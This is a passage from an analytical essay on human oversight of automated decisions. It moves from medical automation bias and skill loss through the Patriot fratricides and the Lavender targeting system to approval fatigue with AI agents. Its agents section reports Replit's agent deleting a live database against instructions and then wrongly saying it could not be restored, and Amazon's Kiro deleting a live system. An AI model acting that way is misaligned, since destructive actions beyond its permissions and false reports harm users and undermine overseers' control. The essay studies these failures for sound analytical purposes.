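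The experiment also differs from the medical ones because the advice was unfair but not inaccurate. Following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did. In later interviews with 13 of them, people said their role was to represent their employer, and they put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They had been told about the bias and could reject the advice, so they had much of the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues require. Many seem to have lacked a reason to use that power, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice.

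HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI suggestions. Four of the five candidates were equally well qualified, so a suggestion could decide between them without giving participants a mistake to find.

### Reviewing the output of language models

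A language model's fluent explanation gives a reviewer more to check, but it can also persuade the reviewer to accept a wrong answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions. Explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, such explanations help laypeople on average only when the AI is right more than about 62 per cent of the time. Primary care physicians did not show this pattern, presumably because they could compare the explanation with their own knowledge.

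Medical knowledge does not always protect people from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which doctors could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how such models work and how to spot their errors. Half then received correct suggestions for six cases, and half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors still anchored on the wrong suggestions. AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias, but the trial shows only that 20 hours of training did not eliminate it, because there was no untrained group, which might have done worse.

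Help from a language model can prevent many errors while introducing a few new ones. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors used written scan reports to classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. The most common mistake among junior doctors was to place the most advanced type of deposit one category too low. They made this mistake 88 times without help and 21 times with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. But of their 800 readings, 33 were right without the model and wrong with it. Most of these 33 involved borderline categories or ambiguously worded reports, so a hospital could tell its doctors to be wary of the model's answers in such cases.

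Review worked well in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5 per cent of its responses, a figure that excludes any they overlooked. They usually caught the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. However, many of the hallucinations were easy to check. In one case, the model described a feature of the heart muscle that a cardiologist could see was not in the scan report. When cardiologists questioned a hallucination, the model corrected it.

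*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify independently. This would explain much of the difference between the cardiology trial and the heart-sound trial, since a doctor listening to a faint murmur has no document to consult.

### Humans, machines and the two combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

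People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people working alone with 55 per cent, and people using the AI with 69 per cent. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also 73 per cent accurate, but people alone reached 81 per cent and people using the AI reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones would struggle to know which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

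This baseline covered mostly older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated it in October with 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. The results were similar. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The checks of the agents' work were small, but the agreement between two nearly separate sets of studies is reassuring.

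Only 171 of the update's 1,955 measurements come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but they cannot test the claim behind human oversight, which is that adding a person improves on what the AI does alone.

Researchers running an experiment can also tell more easily than an agency whether the software or the staff make fewer mistakes. An agency that doesn't know cannot simply choose the better one, so a combination that is never the worst option may be a sensible hedge. The averages also hide large differences between tasks, but the pattern recurs in narrower fields. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a paper on checking whether two photographs show the same person, reviewed earlier studies and found none in which people using AI were more accurate than the AI alone.

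### Skill loss

A reviewer can correct a machine only if she can still do the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs that doctors lose this ability. They studied 19 specialists at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

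The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

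This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before. Doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest rates at the start also saw the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

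The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Skill loss could explain this if the software made up for only part of it, but a change in patients or workload could explain it just as well, because that would lower detection rates both with and without the software.

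Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. Such a loss of attention might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, the type that matters most for cancer, did not change.

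The study therefore justifies a better experiment, such as one that randomly gives some doctors AI and later takes it away, but it doesn't prove that AI makes doctors worse. If the effect is real, comparing days with and without AI after its introduction overstates the software's benefit. In that comparison, the rate rose from 22.4 per cent without AI to 25.3 per cent with it, but the AI days showed no improvement over the period before AI was introduced.

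### What helps reviewers

Feedback is a promising way to improve review. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In only ten were participants told the correct answers as they went along, and a typical experiment gave people 30 cases and no practice. Without feedback, people and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.17. With feedback they tended to do slightly better, by 0.12, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, which was associated with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it.

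This makes sense, because an explanation is only useful to someone who has learned which explanations to believe. But no study in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Feedback is also scarce in many real jobs. A loan officer who turns down an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. A bank could find out by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, and a benefits agency could fully investigate a random sample of claims and send the results to the caseworkers.

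Reviewers also do better when they know where the machine tends to fail. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) draws on an experiment that gave 272 people information about an AI's performance in five different forms. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Showing them how it had performed on similar earlier cases did improve them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. The heart-sound trial gave its participants only an overall performance figure.

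An agency can use the same knowledge to decide which cases to review. In the earlier example of 10,000 housing claims with 500 errors, suppose that 400 of the errors fall among 1,000 claims from people who have recently separated. The reviewer still catches 40 per cent of errors and overturns 3 per cent of correct decisions, but now she sees only those 1,000 claims. She corrects 160 errors and adds 18, which leaves 358 in total. Reviewing all 10,000 claims left 585 errors and took ten times as much work.

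Giving reviewers independent information may help even more. Participants in the heart-sound trial listened to the same recording that the AI had supposedly analysed, and could not examine the patient. Such a reviewer repeats the machine's task, usually less consistently. A caseworker who can phone the claimant can get information that the software can't. If 300 of the 500 errors come from an outdated address register, and phone calls reveal nearly all of them without leading caseworkers to doubt correct decisions, the error rate falls to about 2 per cent.

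Reviewers need time to use any of this, but time alone achieves little. In the heart-sound trial, people could replay each recording as often as they liked and still did not notice that the AI was failing. Extra time is worthwhile when the reviewer has something to look up, somebody to ask or a known weakness to examine.

### When to leave the reviewer out

Removing the human from individual decisions is likely to reduce errors when the machine is clearly more accurate than the reviewer, both have the same evidence, and most of the reviewer's overrides are wrong. The opening block of the heart-sound trial and the fake hotel reviews met these conditions.

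*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* describes five cardiologists who read ultrasound scans of 200 hearts, half of which had a severely narrowed aortic valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they had its help. They still missed the less obvious severe cases even when the AI had flagged them.

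If the AI's flag had automatically sent patients for further examination, none of the severe cases in the study would have depended on a cardiologist accepting it. Some patients with a moderate narrowing, whom the AI also flagged, would have had extra examinations. These would make up a larger share of all examinations in an ordinary clinic, where far fewer than half of patients have severe disease. A hospital could examine every flagged patient automatically and leave treatment decisions to a doctor. This would remove human judgment from the step where it does harm and keep it where the doctor has more information. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that divided the work between people and AI also had better joint results, though this was only a correlation.

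Deciding what to do is harder when the machine and the human are about equally good. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports on a trial in which AI drafts of heart ultrasound reports were no worse than human drafts, within the margin the researchers had set. The cardiologists who checked the drafts could not tell which ones the AI had written, so they could not give those drafts extra scrutiny, even if they contained unusual kinds of error. Whether the cardiologists' checking is worthwhile depends on how many of their corrections are right.

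Any organisation that logs its overrides can test whether they improve decisions. It can give experts a random sample of the overridden cases, without showing them which answer came from the software and which from the reviewer, and count how often the reviewer was right. If the reviewer was right in 30 of 100 cases, the overrides are making decisions worse overall, unless the errors they correct are much more serious than the ones they introduce. Australia's aged care department could have run this test during its trials, when assessors could still override the algorithm.

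Software that is accurate enough to use without review today may not be next year, because its data can go out of date or an update can break it. The heart-sound trial suggests that people who handle one case at a time have difficulty noticing such a decline. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and manufacturers can detect it more easily because they can monitor results across many patients. Checking a random 200 decisions a month would find about ten errors if the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and about 30 if that rate has risen to 15 per cent. Somebody has to establish the right answer in each of those cases without relying on the software, so the organisation still needs people who can do the job themselves.

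## Military targeting and the demand for meaningful human control

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the soldiers who operated it had about a minute to check each automated result. Within eleven days, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

### A minute to decide

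The Patriot air-defence system launches a missile in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and an object's identity is often unclear. Hawley, an army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, writes that its automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

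Early on 23 March, a British Tornado began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw the radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

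Patriot's software classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault that the Tornado's crew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider picture of which aircraft were in the air.

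The crew had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, since they could have held their fire. But almost everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to check. The British inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its path to change. The army had instead trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that waits may not survive if the target is a real anti-radiation missile.

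That trust dated largely from the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley writes that the army grew complacent about Patriot after the war. In 1992 he warned against relying on the automatic mode, without success. The army then cut crews' training and put less experienced people in charge of the consoles.

Trust in the software was also ill-suited to the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong 82 per cent of the time. Patriot did far better, but by Hawley's count two of its 11 engagements hit allied aircraft. The board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile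 attacks, in which most incoming objects are hostile.

### A second look that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher back to ready. This was supposed to give people a chance to check the software's decision before firing.

According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track on 2 April. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted them to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, so his order caused a launch. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

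The military's official summary differs from Hawley's account, in which an officer gave an order without understanding its effect. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch. Neither account supports the idea that adding a person to the process is enough to add a check.

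Nobody faced discipline for either incident. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Hawley says that an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case. He considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews did what the army had trained them to do. It would have put that officer in a moral crumple zone, whereas the people who chose the automatic mode and shortened the training had Hawley's warning and years to reconsider those decisions.

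The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley doubts that requiring operator control achieves much by itself. He writes that American air defence systems had been required to have "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the term. In practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

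### Sparrow's argument

Patriot's designers could have worked out that a descending Tornado met their criteria. In *Killer Robots* (2007), by contrast, the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers future weapons whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, because they choose their own targets and learn from experience. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would be too great a burden. A court could try a human pilot for this war crime, and Sparrow asks whom it could fairly try when the aircraft made the decision.

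The programmers are hard to blame if they warned the military that the weapon might attack the wrong people. Their responsibility also shrinks as the weapon learns and its conduct reflects less of what they wrote, much as parents stop being responsible for what their grown children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but not the massacre, which she could not have foreseen. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for others to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

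So far this resembles Matthias's argument about learning machines. Sparrow adds the premise that an army may kill in war only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, because it owes even its enemies that much respect. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible, as with other unpredictable machines, because she chose to deploy the weapon. Sparrow accepts this for artillery, whose shells sometimes go astray, but thinks it becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the choices. Even if the reply is right, the commander was only reckless, whereas the bombing was murder. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and the rule that holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes is awkward to apply to a machine, which cannot commit a crime. The commander would therefore be to blame, but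 perhaps for a lesser offence. Legislators could narrow that gap by making reckless deployment a serious crime in itself.

Another reply is that a more accurate weapon may kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines feel neither fear nor anger and need not shoot first to protect themselves, so they might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and an autonomous weapon only five, following Sparrow's principle would mean five more civilian deaths, which would be hard to justify to the people killed.

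The number of people who die depends on how many targets an army attacks as well as how accurately it chooses them. If an army's staff choose 100 targets and get 20 per cent wrong, they make 20 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 5,000 targets, the army makes 500 mistakes.

### Lavender as the officers described it

In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system for listing suspected militants in Gaza. Transcend Media Service's *'Lavender'* (2024) reproduces the text. The investigation relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

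The officers said Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be an active militant. The software looked for characteristics it had learned from known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People above a threshold became potential targets, and at its peak the list held 37,000 names. Other software, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home, where the air force could bomb him. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

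About two weeks into the war, according to this account, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. An officer called B., who described his contribution as "a stamp of approval", said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

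B. also said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. His check screened out only women, so it could not catch these mistakes. If the software lists 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 are women, the check removes the ten women and leaves 90 men who are not militants.

The claimed error rate of 10 per cent is also an unreliable guide to how many of the people Lavender listed were lawful targets. B. said that officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short, and that Lavender at times listed police and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one. If the sample counted anyone affiliated with Hamas as a correct result, including employees of its civilian government, fewer than 90 per cent of the people in it would have been lawful targets.

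B. preferred the software to human judgement because he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, a reason close to Arkin's. But he also described constant pressure to produce more targets, which led to the short checks. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the checks would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. An army at war might not want to spare that many analysts, but people still made the decision about staff and pace.

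### What is documented

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

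Human Rights Watch (2024) cites evidence beyond the officers' testimony. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". He said the military had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It could not document when and where the military used such tools, or which other sources of intelligence it combined with them.

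| Claim | Basis | IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| The military has software that rates people by their similarity to known militants | The 2023 presentation, and a 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander that recommends such a machine | It has no AI system that identifies or predicts militants |
| Software reports when a marked person enters a location | Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function | Not addressed in the statement |
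| Lavender listed 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | It denies that a kill list exists |
| A sample showed 90 per cent accuracy | Anonymous officers | No figure given |
| Officers checked only the target's sex, in about 20 seconds | Anonymous officers, with the time coming from B.'s account of his own work | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two anonymous officers | It assesses the expected harm of each strike individually |

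The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial, unless "identifies" refers only to a final decision about a target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides' accounts of the quality of review partly address different things, because the IDF describes its directives and the officers describe what they did.

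The officers' testimony deserves some weight because it implicates them, but outsiders cannot check it. Meyer (2024) wrote in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify their accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems. The 20-second figure should therefore be read as one officer's description of his own work, not a measured average.

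The people Lavender rated had even less chance to check anything. According to Human Rights Watch, the military's tools apparently draw on surveillance of all Gaza's residents, who never consented to it. A man listed by mistake could not find out and had nobody to appeal to.

### Two standards of human control

Many governments and campaigners want international law to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites a 2021 European Parliament report that insisted on it for all AI-enabled weapons. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive that officials revised in 2023. American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise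 it by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon.

The American wording allows systems such as Patriot, which must sometimes intercept missiles faster than anyone can approve each launch. Meaningful human control can also allow them if the crew understand the automatic mode and have the information to know when to stop it, conditions that the Patriot crews of 2003 did not meet.

Lavender does not fire weapons, and officers approved the attacks, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The two standards can still be used to judge what the officers did.

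As reported, the procedure would fail any serious standard of meaningful human control, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. It would pass only if an officer could see why the software had listed a man, could confirm that he was still the one using the phone, and had the time and authority to take him off the list. A commander who understood the error rate would also have to answer for the threshold and for any decision to lower it.

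The American standard is more open to argument. A defender could say that senior officers tested the list, learned how often it was wrong and judged that a brief check was enough for junior militants. This was human judgement, though about a policy rather than each person. A critic would answer that no check is appropriate if it cannot detect the most common mistake. The word "appropriate" does not settle this disagreement. The laws of war are firmer, because they require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to presume in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian. If 100 analysts could have examined the whole list in a month, a 20-second check fell well short of what was feasible.

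If the IDF's account is correct and analysts verified every target independently, its procedure could satisfy both standards. The dispute over Lavender is therefore mostly about facts, which better wording of the standards would not settle. A log of what each analyst opened, and for how long, might resolve it.

### The Geneva decision

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026, these countries agreed at a conference in Geneva to begin developing international rules.

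Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says that more than 100 countries favoured a new law. Seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia still objected after an all-night session. The conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

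Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will run until 2028. Any text needs consensus, so a single government can still block it. Frustrated countries could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

A treaty might also not cover cases like Lavender. If it covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, an army could comply by having an officer approve each name on a list, however quickly. A US-led declaration from 2023 covers military AI more broadly, but it is nonbinding. Meyer reported in April 2024 that more than 50 countries had signed it, but that Israel, Russia and China had not.

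### Who may set the limits

Without binding rules, a supplier can try to set its own limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October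 to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a democratic argument for deciding alone how the military uses a model. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives, and a commander should not discover during an operation that a supplier disapproves of it. But a supplier often knows its model's weaknesses better than any commander. If it sells the model without restrictions and hopes that officers will allow for those weaknesses, there may be nobody who both understands the system and is accountable for its use.

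The strength of the government's security argument depends largely on the kind of limit. When a contract rules out autonomous weapons from the start, the Pentagon knows what it is buying and can go to another company if it objects. It is far more dangerous for a company to be able to alter the model while soldiers depend on it, and the security argument is strongest there. The argument is a much weaker reason to penalise a company for asking for a contract that rules out autonomous weapons.

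One supplier can achieve little alone, since the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that may accept the terms Anthropic refused. The courts cannot easily set limits instead. Both rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the military may let AI choose whom to kill. Congress could decide that, and its limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

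## AI agents: one person supervising many automated actions

An officer who worked with Lavender described approving targets after only a very brief check. Office workers who use AI agents can end up approving actions the same way, because an agent can request permission faster than a person can properly review the requests.

### Where a person can step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages to other agents. Most agents use a language model to turn a goal into a plan. The model picks a tool for the first step, uses the result to choose the next step, and repeats this until the task seems finished. It then writes a report.

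Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to refund the delivery charge to everyone whose parcel arrived late in November. The agent compares the courier's dates with the promised ones, finds 180 late parcels, issues the refunds, emails the customers and reports the total. But it used the date of the courier's first delivery attempt, so it missed 40 customers who received their parcels days after that.

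The manager could approve each refund, but all 180 are correct, and she would never be asked about the 40 missing customers. She could set permissions in advance, such as a limit of €10 per refund, which would contain some mistakes but not reveal this one. She could watch the agent and interrupt it if she noticed the problem in time. She could check the log afterwards to see which date the agent used, but by then the emails would have gone out. Her best chance of catching the mistake is to read the plan before the agent starts.

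Permissions are reliable only if software enforces them. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Jason Lemkin tried out an agent from the coding company Replit in 2025 and told it not to touch live data. The agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore it. If the agent had been technically unable to change the database, it could not have deleted it, even if it ignored his instruction. Its false answer is also a reason to take the log from the systems that carry out the actions rather than from the agent's account.

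### Two hundred approvals a day

If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to read and decide on, reviewing them takes 100 minutes of one person's time. Reviewing the requests from ten such agents takes 1,000 minutes, more than two eight-hour days.

| Agents | Requests a day | Time needed at 30 seconds each | Time available per request in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
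| 1 | 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 144 seconds |
| 5 | 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 10 | 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 4,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 7 seconds |

A person who spent all day reviewing requests from ten agents would have less time for each one than the 20 seconds that the officer B. said he spent on each of Lavender's targets. Even thirty seconds would probably be too little when the requests come from ten different tasks, because the person has to remember each agent's task and what it has already done. The agents also sit idle while they wait for an answer, which gives the person a reason to hurry.

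Users can avoid this load by letting agents act with fewer approvals. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes "management by exception", in which software assigns a whole backlog of tasks to agents and the person steps in only when something fails.

### What users do in practice

The most detailed public figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. In the company's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent for people who had reached 750 sessions.

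Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for individual actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them. A quarter of sessions start with permission checks switched off.

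The 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself prove that people are rubber-stamping, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. Better evidence comes from a study that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6 per cent stopped it. About 17 per cent did so when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

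Anthropic had also built a classifier, a model that checks each command and blocks the risky ones. It stopped 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. Adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers blocked just six commands that the classifier let through.

The gap is too large to be easily explained by the testers having less to lose than people working on their own code, or by Anthropic profiting when customers leave its agent running. Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

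In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, reports that its own automated review interrupts the user in about 7 per cent of chats.

### Less approval and more interruption

Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they now watch and intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" can be an improvement, because someone who reads little but steps in at the right moment has more control than someone who approves everything without reading it.

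The increase in interruptions is only partial evidence of such monitoring. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she switches approval off, she can stop the agent only by interrupting, so her interruptions could increase even if she were paying less attention than before. Anthropic found that people interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information in 32 per cent of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Others already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they correct the agent in only about 3 per cent of turns.

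Interrupting an agent also works only if the person notices the problem before the damage is permanent. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon's agent Kiro was fixing a fault in a tool that shows customers their cloud computing costs in December 2025 when it deleted the live system to rebuild it. It finished the deletion before anyone could step in, which caused a 13-hour outage in mainland China.

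Amazon blamed the outage on "user error" because the engineer's permissions had been broader than appropriate. Medsker and Virmani consider the engineer an example of Elish's moral crumple zone. Narrower permissions might well have prevented the outage, but that does not make the engineer solely responsible for it. Amazon required two people to approve such changes when engineers made them, but had not extended the rule to agents.

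A better arrangement would require human approval only for actions that cannot be undone. In Anthropic's February study, the company's own model classified nearly a million agent actions from a wide range of customers and judged only 0.8 per cent to be irreversible. If that share held for the 2,000 daily requests of ten agents, a person would have 16 to review. At five minutes each, that would take 80 minutes, less than it takes to approve one agent's requests at 30 seconds each. The other actions could run within fixed limits, with a log and a way to stop them.

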